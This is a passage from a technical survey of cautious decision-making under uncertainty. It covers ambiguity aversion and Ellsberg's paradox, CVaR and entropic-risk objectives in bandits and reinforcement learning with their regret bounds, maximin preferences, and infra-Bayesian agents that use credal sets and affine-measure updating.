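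These costs are not equally serious. An agent that loses a dollar for certain fails by its own standard, whereas one that sticks to its plan gets the highest minimum it could have secured in advance. Infra-Bayesian agents, whose hypotheses contain sets of distributions, avoid the reversal by sticking to their plans, using an update rule that tracks rewards in cases that did not occur. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether one insists that an agent's beliefs reflect only its evidence.

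### Sure-loss bets

Another argument concerns combinations of bets. Soares considers a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. One ticket pays $1.10 on heads, another pays $1.10 on tails, and each costs 50 cents. A maximin agent refuses either ticket alone, because in the worst case its expected loss is 6 cents, but accepts the pair, which gains 10 cents for certain. If the agent already owns both tickets but values each separately, at its worst-case expected value of 44 cents, it would sell each for 45 cents and so give up a certain $1.10 for 90 cents.

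An agent that values its holdings as a whole avoids this mistake, because selling one ticket would leave it exposed on the other. *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*, a forum post, compares a bet on red to a pair of boots, a bet on black to two left boots, and a bet on yellow to two right boots. Someone who wants pairs will price a left boot differently depending on which boots they already own, and nobody can exploit them for it.

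Coin tosses are harder to deal with. The post's agent gives black a probability between 2/9 and 4/9, and black and yellow together a probability of 2/3. If the prize is 9 units of utility, a bet on either colour has a minimum expected value of 2, while a bet on whichever colour a fair coin selects has an expected value of exactly 3. But after the coin lands, the agent holds a bet on a single colour, and the minimum is 2 again. An agent that thought no further ahead would give up half a unit for another toss, and would do the same after each toss. After 19 such trades it would have given up 9.5 units, more than the 9 the bet can return.

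The post's agent refuses the second toss because it remembers the first. It still values its bet at 3 because of the bet it would have held if the coin had landed the other way. The post compares this to the economist Mark Machina's example of a mother who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat and does not want to toss again afterwards. Ellsberg's choices therefore do not by themselves make an agent exploitable. But two agents with the same bet and the same evidence about the urn can now behave differently because one of them got its bet through a coin toss, which again violates Al-Najjar and Weinstein's requirement. A commenter on the post objects that the agent would still pay to remove ambiguity without raising its expected utility. That is a loss only if there is a single right prior for calculating expected utility, which is the point in dispute.

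### Where the prior comes from

Gilboa and Marinacci point out that the axioms require an agent to have a prior but don't specify which one. Online calculators estimated the same man's risk of heart disease at both 25 and 53 per cent. Insurance that costs $40 and pays $100 if he develops the disease is a bad buy at the lower figure and a good one at the higher. Gilboa and Marinacci argue that if he had good reasons for choosing one figure, other people should agree with him. If he had none, it is hard to see why it would be rational to base an important decision on it.

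A Bayesian can answer that he has to decide about the insurance anyway, and that the choice of a credal set needs justifying too. The range from 25 to 53 per cent depends on which five calculators someone happened to find. Widening the set to be safe can also paralyse the agent. Soares imagines a tennis match that is already over, and a logical sentence that is true if and only if Anabel won. An agent that has not worked out whether the sentence is true, and allows both 0 and 1 as its probability, will refuse a bet on either player at odds of a billion to one in its favour.

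Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the usual theories fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational, but argues that a single prior cannot represent real ignorance. Nehring holds that the rational response to ambiguity is robustness, which means making a choice that gives due weight to every reasonable prior. The argument uses a version of Pascal's wager with many rival gods. A secular life is worth −10 if some god exists and 0 otherwise. Following a particular faith is worth 9 if its god exists, −11 if a rival god exists and −1 if there is none. A faith is then better than a secular life only if its god has a probability above 5 per cent.

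Suppose there are 25 faiths with equal evidence for each. Any reason for picking one is an equally good reason for picking another, so choosing a faith amounts to a lottery. The lottery is worth −10.2 if a god exists and −1 if not, which is worse than a secular life in both cases, so the robust choice is a secular life. This argument would not apply if only one faith were available, so the better choice between that faith and a secular life can depend on which other faiths are available. Nehring accepts this violation of the usual consistency conditions because robustness, on this view, is a property of a choice from a particular menu and not of the option itself.

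Robustness in this sense does not lead to Ellsberg's choices. Under Nehring's tentative rule, an agent tosses a fair coin between two options whenever some of its priors favour one and some the other, so it tosses a coin between red and black. It would do the same if the urn held 40 red balls and 50 others, although an agent with an even prior over black and yellow would bet on red. An agent can avoid such coin tosses by narrowing its set of priors, but that requires the kind of judgement the set was meant to make unnecessary.

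### A prior that leaves out the truth

None of the coherence arguments ensures that the prior includes the truth. The agent described earlier assumes a fixed bias, although the coin's runs of heads and tails keep doubling in length. It is coherent and would never pay to avoid information, but if it guesses each flip from its current estimate, it will be wrong for about the first third of every long run, however many flips it sees. Guessing that each flip will repeat the last result would be wrong only about 20 times in the first million flips.

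For such cases, Soares advises widening one's error bars and expecting surprises. A Bayesian can also reserve some probability for hypotheses it has not thought of. But Bayes' rule can raise the weight of a hypothesis only if that hypothesis assigns probabilities to the data, and "something else" does not, which is a serious problem for a learning agent with a single prior. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, a later forum post, makes a related distinction between a probability derived from a model of the world and one derived from reasoning about one's own ignorance. Credal sets do not automatically solve this learning problem, since a set containing only coins with a fixed bias would also leave out the truth.

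### Which risk aversion survives

The Bayesian position rejects ambiguity aversion and accepts risk aversion only if a concave utility function can express it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein mention Peter Wakker's argument that aversion to information is typical of all theories that depart from expected utility, including those with a single known distribution.

The earlier agent, which mixes the mean with CVaR, prefers D (5 million dollars on tickets 2 to 11) to C (1 million on tickets 1 to 11) in Allais's problem. If it learns before choosing that the ticket is among the first 11, C becomes a certain million and D becomes a 10/11 chance of 5 million. D then has a CVaR of 0 and is worth only 0.91 million to the agent, so it switches to C. If the agent foresees this switch, it will pay up to $78,000 (the amount by which it initially values D above C) not to learn whether the ticket is among the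 first 11, even though it knows all the odds. Anyone who wants an agent to use such a rule therefore cannot reject ambiguity aversion merely because it can reverse plans or make information unwelcome.

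## Caution about outcomes: risk measures in bandits and reinforcement learning

Despite these problems, much of the machine-learning work on cautious agents has the agent maximise a risk measure instead of the expected reward. The case for this is strongest when good outcomes cannot make up for a bad one. *Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit* describes a drug trial in which the best dose for the average patient badly harms 5 per cent of patients. A slightly less effective dose that spares them may be preferable, but an algorithm that maximises the average effect will not look for it. A sufficiently concave utility function would also favour the weaker dose, but CVaR's one parameter is easy to interpret as the share of patients the designer is most worried about.

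Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, compares using a risk measure with preparing for the worst of several environments. The worst-case approach can reduce performance in the vast majority of cases to improve it in a very unlikely one. A risk measure accounts for how likely each bad outcome is, but the agent then has to learn these likelihoods.

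### Regret under a risk measure

In a bandit, the best arm is now the one with the highest mean-variance score, CVaR or entropic value. For CVaR at level α, the regret over N rounds is

Σ_t [CVaR_α(best arm) − CVaR_α(arm pulled in round t)].

This concerns the risk of each single reward, whereas *Index-Based Policy for Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit* (Xu, Haskell and Ye, 2018) compares the risk of the whole list of rewards that the agent collects with the risk of the best arm. *Generalized Risk-Aversion in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zimin, Ibsen-Jensen and Chatterjee, 2014) argues that a regret defined this way can penalize an agent for switching between equally good arms. Suppose the score is the mean minus the variance. An arm that always gives a reward of 0.5 scores 0.5, and so does an arm with a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.1. An agent that alternates between them collects rewards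 that score only 0.4975, because the difference between the two means adds to the variance.

### One algorithm, step by step

An upper-confidence-bound algorithm rates each arm by the highest value that the arm could plausibly have, given the data so far, and pulls the arm with the highest rating. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, designed one for CVaR, called Bernstein-UCB. It uses the earlier formula for CVaR, the highest value of ξ − (average shortfall of the reward below ξ)/α over all thresholds ξ. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. On each round, the agent does the following:

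1. For each arm and each threshold ξ between 0 and 1, it averages the shortfalls of the rewards it has seen from that arm.
2. It subtracts a bonus of √(2αL/n) + L/n from this average. Here n is the number of times it has pulled the arm, and L is the logarithm of (number of arms × N / δ), where δ is the probability with which the guarantee may fail.
3. It puts the reduced shortfall into the CVaR formula and finds the threshold that gives the highest value, which is the arm's rating.
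4. It pulls the arm with the highest rating and records the reward.

Reducing the shortfall raises the CVaR estimate, so an arm the agent has rarely pulled gets a high estimate. If the agent pulls such an arm, either the arm is good or the new data lower its estimate.

Of the two arms compared earlier, the gamble pays 1 with a chance of 0.9 and the other pays 0.85 for certain. With α at 0.5, their CVaRs are 0.8 and 0.85. With a million rounds and δ at 0.01, L is about 19.1. If 90 per cent of its pulls have paid 1, the gamble's rating is about 2.06 after 100 pulls, which is uninformative because it is higher than any possible reward. After 10,000 pulls, the rating is about 0.89. In a typical run, the agent pulls the gamble about 23,000 times, for a CVaR regret of about 1,200, compared with 50,000 for an agent that always gambled.

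Wang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret with A arms is at most 4L√(AN/α) + 16AL²/α. For this example the bound is about 176,000, more than any agent could lose on these two arms. The bound is useful mainly for showing how regret grows with N, A and 1/α.

### Why the samples are enough

The agent's estimates improve because repeated independent draws from the same distribution reveal that distribution. With 10,000 draws, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that, for every reward level at once, the share of observed rewards below that level is within 0.014 of the true probability. This follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which holds for every distribution.

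The agent also needs a risk measure that changes little when the distribution changes little. If F(x) is the probability of a reward of at most x, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

CVaR_α = 1 − ∫₀¹ min(F(x)/α, 1) dx.

If two cumulative distribution functions never differ by more than d, their CVaRs differ by at most d/α. With 10,000 draws, the error in estimated CVaR is at most 0.027 when α is 0.5 and at most 0.27 when α is 0.05.

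Zimin and colleagues show that logarithmic regret is possible for every score that is a continuous function of an arm's mean and variance. The coefficient of log N in their bound depends on the type of continuity. When the score is the mean minus a multiple of the variance, the coefficient grows like 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap between an arm's score and the best score. When the score uses the standard deviation instead, it grows like 1/Δ³, because the standard deviation changes very fast when the variance is near zero.

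Learning can fail when the score is a discontinuous function of an arm's mean and variance. Suppose the score is very bad at an arm's true mean and variance but very good at all nearby values. The agent's estimates will almost never equal the true values exactly, so an optimistic agent keeps pulling the arm. The numerical example that Zimin and colleagues give uses variances too large for rewards between 0 and 1, but the argument doesn't depend on those numbers. A rule that accepts only arms with a variance below some limit is also discontinuous. Learning can fail under this rule only if an arm's variance is exactly at the limit, though arms close to the limit require many more pulls.

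### Why a small α costs more data

The error bound of d/α is too pessimistic for small α. At the best threshold, which is the α-quantile of the rewards, the shortfall is positive with probability at most α, so its variance is at most α. The average of n shortfalls then has a standard error of at most √(α/n), and dividing by α gives 1/√(αn). This is why the bonus in Bernstein-UCB contains √α. With α = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the bound on the standard error is about 0.045.

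No algorithm can do much better than this. Wang and colleagues consider two arms that pay 1 with probabilities 1 − α and 1 − α + ε, and 0 otherwise. The first has a CVaR of 0 and the second a CVaR of ε/α. If α is 0.05, the arms differ in CVaR by 0.1 when one pays 0 with probability 5 per cent and the other with probability 4.5 per cent. It takes about 7,600 pulls before this half-point difference is twice the standard error of an estimated probability. If α is 0.5, the same difference in CVaR corresponds to probabilities of 50 and 45 per cent, and about 400 pulls are enough. From such pairs, they derive a lower bound on expected regret proportional to √((A − 1)N/α) for α below one half. Bernstein-UCB matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, even for arms whose rewards take only a few values. An earlier algorithm, Brown-UCB, had the same dependence on α but required continuous rewards.

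### Logarithmic regret and Thompson sampling

Square-root bounds hold for even the hardest set of arms for a given N. For a fixed set of arms with clear gaps between them, regret can grow as slowly as log N, because the agent needs to recheck the worse arms less and less often. *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for Gaussian CVaR Bandits* (Chang, Zhu and Tan, 2020) proves a logarithmic bound for arms with Gaussian losses of unknown mean and variance. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws possible parameters for each arm from its posterior and acts as if they were true. Here, the parameters are a mean and a variance, from which the agent computes each arm's CVaR. If any arms have a CVaR within a preset limit, the agent picks the one among them with the lowest drawn mean loss. Otherwise, it picks the arm with the lowest CVaR.

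Chang and colleagues measure regret in CVaR only when no arm truly meets the risk limit, and in that case the regret grows logarithmically. Their formula for the CVaR of a Gaussian loss multiplies the mean by a factor that should be 1, so the constants in their bound are unreliable. The logarithmic rate should not depend on this factor.

More recent work needs weaker assumptions. Most bounds for the CVaR of rewards applied only to bounded rewards until *Preference-centric Bandits* (2025) extended them to sub-Gaussian ones, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Chang (2026), in *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards*, avoids assuming that the arms are Gaussian. The agent keeps all the rewards it has seen from an arm, gives them random weights, applies the risk measure to the weighted sample and pulls the arm with the highest result.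 For each inferior arm, the regret is

Δ log N / D, plus terms that grow more slowly than log N.

Here Δ is the arm's gap in risk value, and D is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how different two distributions are) between the arm's distribution and one that would match the best arm. The leading term equals a known lower bound, so no consistent algorithm can improve on it. The result covers any continuous risk measure, including CVaR, mean-variance and, for bounded rewards, entropic risk. But it requires the rewards to have a bounded density, which rules out arms whose reward is always either 0 or 1. Bernstein-UCB has no such restriction.

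### Reinforcement learning with CVaR

In reinforcement learning, actions also affect what happens next. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among S states and chooses one of A actions at each step. The current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. An episode lasts H steps, and its return is the sum of its rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

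An agent can apply CVaR to the return of a whole episode, or at each step to the value of what remains. For the earlier pair of independent rewards, each 1 or 0 with equal probability, the CVaR of the total at level 0.5 is 0.5. If the agent applies CVaR at each step instead, the second reward has value 0 and so does the first, so the pair has value 0. Step-by-step CVaR is more cautious here, and a regret bound for one version does not give a bound for the other.

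Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first regret bound for the CVaR of the whole return. Their agent estimates the transition probabilities and then moves some probability towards an imaginary state that always pays the maximum reward. It moves more for actions it has rarely tried, which makes them attractive. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the regret over K episodes is at most of order

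(1/α) √(S³AHK),

ignoring logarithms. The growth with K is the best possible, but the dependence on α, S and H is not.

Wang and colleagues improved this bound with an algorithm called CVaR-UCBVI. The best action can depend on past rewards as well as the current state, because an agent that has already collected a lot is less likely to end up in the bad tail. Their agent therefore starts each episode with a budget, the threshold ξ from the CVaR formula, and subtracts each reward from it. It needs only the state and the remaining budget to choose actions, and it tries to keep the expected budget left at the end small, counting a negative remainder as zero. The regret is of order √(SAK)/α, smaller than the earlier bound by a factor of S√H, which is 500 for 100 states and 25 steps. The analysis assumes that the agent knows the reward distributions and learns only the transitions.

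This left the upper bound a factor of 1/√α above the lower bound, which is of order √(SAK/α). Wang and colleagues closed this gap only for returns with a density above some positive minimum. Their proof required the chosen budget to be close to the α-quantile of the return, which can be impossible to locate from samples. For instance, the sample median of fair coin flips keeps switching between 0 and 1 however many flips there are.

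Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, shows that the same algorithm achieves a leading regret term of √(SAK/α) without this assumption. The proof bounds the variance of the shortfall without locating the quantile. The agent picks the budget ξ with the highest estimated CVaR, which is ξ − (estimated shortfall)/α. A budget of 0 gives an estimate of 0, so the chosen budget's estimate must be at least 0. Since ξ is at most 1, the estimated shortfall is then at most α. The variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 is no larger than its mean, so the variance of the shortfall is also at most α, plus an allowance for estimation error.

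The remaining terms of the bound still grow like 1/α, and the leading term dominates only after many episodes. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.05, Chen's condition requires more than 6 billion episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound is therefore nearly optimal in the long run, but it guarantees much less over the number of episodes most agents will run.

*A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2024) extends the budget method to a family of risk measures that includes CVaR and entropic risk, by running ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms on states that include the budget. *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023) gives regret bounds for the same family when risk is applied afresh at each step. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk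 Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) proves a regret bound of order √K, up to a logarithmic factor, for an agent that describes states by a limited number of features.

The added difficulty of a small tail share α is specific to the tail of the rewards. If the objective is instead the tail of the agent's regret under a prior, *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a lower bound that grows only with the square root of log(1/(4α)). But a lower bound alone does not show that any algorithm achieves it.

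### The exponential cost of entropic risk

Without discounting, entropic risk gives the same value whether the agent applies it to the whole return or step by step, so the agent can plan backwards from the end of the episode without tracking a budget. However, learning can require exponentially more data.

Suppose an episode has 10 steps and each reward is at most 1. A risky policy returns 10, except in about one episode in 22,000 (probability exp(−10)), when it fails and returns 0. With θ at 1, its entropic value is 10 − log 2, or about 9.31, so the agent should prefer a policy that always returns 9.5. But the agent will typically need tens of thousands of episodes to see one failure. This risk of failure lowers CVaR at level 0.05 by only about 0.01. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, use such rare failures to prove that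 the exponential sample complexity is unavoidable for risk-averse agents.

To estimate entropic risk, the agent averages exp(−R/θ) over returns R. When returns range from 0 to H, exp(−R/θ) can vary by a factor of exp(H/θ). *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) attributes the exponential factor in its regret bound to this variation, and notes that the factor is hard to avoid without further assumptions about the distribution.

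The first regret bounds, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), had an additional factor of exp(H²/θ), which is about 10⁴³ in the example above. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, traced this factor to an analysis that allowed errors to grow by a factor of up to exp(H/θ) at each of the H steps. They tracked errors in the exponential of the value instead, which reduced the growth to at most exp(1/θ) per step and removed the extra factor. A factor of order exp(H/θ) remains, and their lower bound also grows exponentially with H.

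A related question is how many samples an agent needs to find a nearly optimal policy. Two papers from 2026 settle the exponent in that number. The best previous upper bound grew like exp(2H/θ), and the lower bound like exp(H/θ).

| H/θ | exp(H/θ) | exp(2H/θ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 485 million |

Essakine and Vernade give an algorithm that matches the smaller exponent for an agent that learns by playing whole episodes. They also replace H with the largest total reward an episode can produce, which may be much less than H if most steps give no reward.

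Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, reach the smaller exponent for endless tasks in which rewards are discounted by a factor γ at each step. The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) replaces H. With discounting, the step-by-step and whole-return versions of entropic risk differ, and their result concerns the step-by-step version. It assumes a simulator that the agent can query for any state and action, and it leaves a gap polynomial in the effective horizon.

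The improvements therefore make mild caution practical, but not extreme caution. The exponential factor is below 3 when θ is at least as large as the highest possible return, but it is 485 million when θ is a twentieth of that return, and the lower bounds show that no general method can avoid it.

### What the guarantees assume

All of these learning guarantees assume that probabilities are stable. For bandits, Xu and colleagues explicitly assume that successive pulls of an arm are independent draws from one distribution, and that pulling an arm does not change any of the distributions. The equivalent assumption in reinforcement learning is that each state and action has the same transition probabilities in every episode. Each arm or policy then has one reference distribution. The agent's data come from this distribution, and the agent's score is the risk measure applied to it.

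The bonus in Bernstein-UCB covers only sampling error, so it does not protect the agent if this assumption fails. Suppose the earlier arm, whose chance of giving a reward of 1 can move between 0.4 and 0.8, has stayed at 0.7 for 10,000 rounds. The agent's estimate of CVaR at level 0.5 settles near 0.4, with a small bonus. If the chance then drops to 0.4, the true CVaR is 0. The agent is most confident just before the drop, and its data contain no sign that the drop is coming.

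Wang and colleagues mention that the CVaR of a return can be rewritten as an expected return under the worst changes to the transition probabilities within a certain set. But that set is built around the true transition probabilities, so the agent still has to learn them from representative data.

*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) avoids the need for a stable loss distribution by changing the goal. Its method adjusts decisions as losses arrive, even if an adversary chooses them, and aims to keep the CVaR of the losses so far at or below a target, up to an error that vanishes over time. This guarantee applies to the losses the agent has incurred. It does not identify the arm with the best CVaR, and when an adversary chooses the losses, there may be no fixed distribution under which one arm is best.

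## Caution about hypotheses: maximin and infra-Bayesian agents

A maximin agent needs only a credal set for each action, not a reference distribution. Economists first derived the maximin rule from assumptions about preferences. Learning theorists later adopted it because it lets an agent use an incomplete description of its environment.

### The axioms behind the minimum

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out which preferences the maximin rule describes. In their framework, an act gives a lottery over prizes in each state of the world, with known odds for the lotteries but not for the states. Most of their axioms are standard in expected utility theory: preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. Two further axioms replace the usual independence axiom.

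- Certainty-independence: a person who prefers one act to another still does so after mixing both, in the same proportions, with an act that gives the same lottery in every state.
- Uncertainty aversion: if a person is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of the two is at least as good as either.

Ellsberg's urn shows why full independence must be dropped. With the earlier credal set, the $100 bet on red is worth 33.3 and the bet on black is worth 0. Mixing each bet equally with a sure $50 gives 41.7 and 25, so red stays ahead. Mixing each equally with a bet on yellow instead reverses the order. Red and yellow together are worth 16.7, because there may be no yellow balls, while black and yellow together are worth 33.3, because black and yellow balls always total 60. Certainty-independence allows this reversal because it covers only mixtures with sure payments, which cannot hedge anything.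 Uncertainty aversion requires the person to see hedging as helpful, or at least harmless.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some utility function u and some closed convex set C of probability distributions represent them, with the value of an act f given by

min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

The proof uses three properties of these values. Adding a constant to an act's utilities adds the same constant to its value, and doubling them doubles its value. The sum of two acts is worth at least the sum of their separate values, because one may hedge the other. For any given act, a separating-hyperplane argument then yields a probability distribution under which that act's expected utility equals its value and every other act's expected utility is at least its own value. Collecting these distributions gives C. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent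 between all acts.

The theorem doesn't specify which distributions belong in C or how C should change as data come in, and a learning agent needs to know both.

### Leaving part of the world undescribed

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning agents that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (Diffractor) began publishing in 2020. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* starts from the problem of realizability. An agent can only work with hypotheses that are easier to compute than the agent itself. The real world contains the agent, and may contain other agents that are even more complex, so no hypothesis the agent can use describes the world completely. Kosoy and Appel therefore want an agent that does well whenever the world has some simple properties, even if the rest is intractable.

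In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy illustrates this with an infinite sequence of bits. One hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is 0, with no restriction on the odd-numbered bits. The corresponding credal set contains every distribution under which the even bits are certain to be 0. A Bayesian who averages over this set to express the same idea gets a single distribution, which also assigns definite probabilities to the odd bits.

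These extra predictions can lead to losses. Suppose an agent can pass or bet on each bit, gaining 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. An agent that uses only Kosoy's hypothesis bets on the even bits and passes on the odd ones, so it gains 500 over 1,000 bits whatever the odd bits are. A Bayesian agent that always bets on the bit it considers more likely can do worse. For any such agent, there is a sequence in which every even bit is 0 and every odd bit is the opposite of the agent's guess. The agent loses 500 on the odd bits and gains at most 500 on the even ones, so its total is at most 0. Computing this sequence takes only slightly more work than running the agent, but the sequence is outside the agent's hypothesis class, so the agent never learns to stop betting.

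A partial hypothesis is useful only if it rules something out. "Anything can happen" is true of every environment, but it usually guarantees no more than the worst possible reward. Infra-Bayesian agents still depend on their designers to include regularities that hold, though this is a much weaker requirement than including a full description of the world.

### Hypotheses and maximin regret

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives each arm a credal set, and Kosoy lets the actual distribution within that set depend in any way on the round, the arm and everything that has happened so far. One can picture an adversary, which Diffractor and Vanessa call Murphy, choosing the distribution to hurt the agent. The adversary need not exist; it represents whatever the hypothesis leaves out, such as a patient's medical history or drivers' moods. If these factors turn out to be harmless, the agent does better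 than its guarantee.

Kosoy's maximin regret is N times the maximin value minus the expected total reward the learner would have if the adversary treated it as badly as the hypothesis permits.

Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that several hypotheses can be true at once. Suppose one arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 on every round, and the only other arm pays 1 with probability 0.5. The hypothesis that the first arm's probability stays between 0.4 and 0.8 is true and has a maximin value of 0.5. It is also true that the probability stays between 0.6 and 0.8, and that it is always 0.7, and these hypotheses have maximin values of 0.6 and 0.7. An agent with low regret under every hypothesis in its class must earn about as much as the highest maximin value among the true ones. If the class contains the sharpest hypothesis, the agent has to find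 the first arm, whereas an agent with only the vaguest hypothesis could pull the second arm forever. The designer can therefore raise the standard by adding sharper hypotheses, but the agent then has a larger class to learn.

### Why not regret in hindsight?

Adversarial bandit theory compares the agent with the best fixed action in hindsight. Kosoy notes that this benchmark is not well defined here, because the adversary chooses an outcome only for the arm the agent pulls, so there is no fact about what reward the other arms would have given.

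An agent may be unable to match such a benchmark even where one can define it. Appel and Kosoy cite a result by Tian and colleagues for environments with states, where regret against the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. For example, an episode might have 20 steps with two possible actions at each, and an opponent who gives a reward of 1 only if the agent's actions match a secret sequence. The best policy in hindsight gets this reward in every episode. But there are about a million sequences, and a failed attempt rules out only one, so the agent will need about half a million episodes on average to find the right one. If the hypothesis also allows the opponent to never give a reward, the maximin value is 0 and the agent has no maximin regret during its search.

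The maximin benchmark avoids this problem because it is a weaker standard. In the example, even an agent that never looks for the secret sequence has no maximin regret. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to exploit the sequence.

### Updating without reversing a plan

A maximin agent that makes several decisions must also account for what it observes. In the earlier example, an agent with a $100 prize on yellow abandoned its plan to bet on black because it updated each distribution by Bayes' rule. Diffractor and Vanessa use a smaller example to show what this updating leaves out.

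An agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". In the COPY environment, it gets 1 if it names the side it saw and 0 otherwise. In the REVERSE HEADS environment, it gets 0.5 on tails, whatever it says. On heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent does not know which environment it is in and assigns no probabilities to the two.

| Plan | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Minimum |
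|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side showing | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Name the opposite side | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Among plans that do not randomise, always saying "tails" is best. Now suppose the coin shows heads. This had a probability of one half in both environments, so Bayes' rule leaves the agent as uncertain between them as before. Saying "heads" gets 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" gets 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both choices have a minimum of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

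The agent has forgotten how well it would have done if the coin had shown tails. Under its plan, that case contributes 0.5 to its expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If we add these amounts back, saying "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The minimum is now 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", as it was before the toss.

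To keep this information, an infra-Bayesian agent replaces each probability distribution with an affine measure. This is a pair (m, b), where m is a measure whose total need not be 1 and b is a number, the offset. The pair values a reward function f at

∫ f dm + b,

and the agent takes the minimum over all pairs in its set. After an observation, it restricts m to the cases that are still possible without scaling the total back up to 1, and adds to b the expected reward from the cases it has ruled out. As Kosoy explains on AXRP, the size of m records how likely the agent was to end up in this situation, and the offset records its expected reward in the situations that did not occur. The agent can then shift and rescale the whole set for convenience, since applying the same shift and scale to every pair does not change the order of its options.

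The same method prevents the reversal with Ellsberg's urn. Let p be the prior probability of black. After the agent hears "not yellow", the measure gives one third to red and p to black, and the offset is 100 × (2/3 − p), the expected value of the prize the agent would have won on yellow. A bet on red is then worth 100 − 100p, which can be as low as 33.3. A bet on black is worth 100p + 66.7 − 100p, which is 66.7 for any p, so the agent bets on black, as it had planned.

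This solution keeps every distribution in the set, whereas Hanany and Klibanoff propose discarding some. But it does not resolve Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objection about sunk costs, since an agent that never stood to win anything on yellow has an offset of 0 and still bets on red. The offset also depends on the agent's reward function, so one cannot separate the agent's beliefs from its goals as neatly as with a Bayesian agent.

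Bandit learners often don't need affine measures. In Kosoy's bandits, an arm has the same credal set on every round regardless of what happened before, so no earlier bet hedges a later one. A learner can also avoid updating by choosing a complete plan in advance and following it.

### Pessimistic within a hypothesis, optimistic across hypotheses

The minimum in these agents covers only the distributions inside one hypothesis. Across hypotheses, an infra-Bayesian agent can have an ordinary prior π. It then values a policy at

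Σ_h π(h) × min over P in h(policy) of E_P[total reward].

Here h(policy) is the set of distributions that h allows when the agent follows that policy. If every policy does equally badly under a hypothesis, that hypothesis adds the same amount to each policy's score and doesn't affect the choice. This answers a common worry about worst-case reasoning, that an agent will be paralysed by a disaster it cannot influence. A disaster that the agent could make slightly less bad would still affect its choice, but only in proportion to the hypothesis's prior weight.

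Taking the minimum over the hypotheses themselves leads to very different behaviour. Suppose a safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and a second arm gives 1 or 0. Under a favourable hypothesis, the second arm's chance of giving 1 is always between 0.6 and 0.8. Under an unfavourable one, it can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. The favourable hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.9.

| Treatment of the two hypotheses | Value of the second arm | Arm chosen |
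|---|---|---|
| Average with the prior | 0.54 | Second |
| Take the worse hypothesis | 0 | Safe |
| Take the better hypothesis | 0.6 | Second |

An agent that judges each arm by the worse hypothesis never pulls the second arm, so it never gets evidence about that arm. If the favourable hypothesis is true, the agent loses at least 0.1 per round forever. An agent that averages over the hypotheses does better here, but it would also stay with the safe arm if it looked only one round ahead and gave the favourable hypothesis a prior weight below five sixths.

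The optimistic agent pulls the second arm and can recover if the favourable hypothesis is false. Suppose it abandons that hypothesis when its total reward after n pulls is more than 2.15√n below 0.6n. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of such a shortfall at any given n is at most about 1 in 10,000. If the arm pays nothing, the agent switches to the safe arm after 13 pulls, having given up 6.5 in reward.

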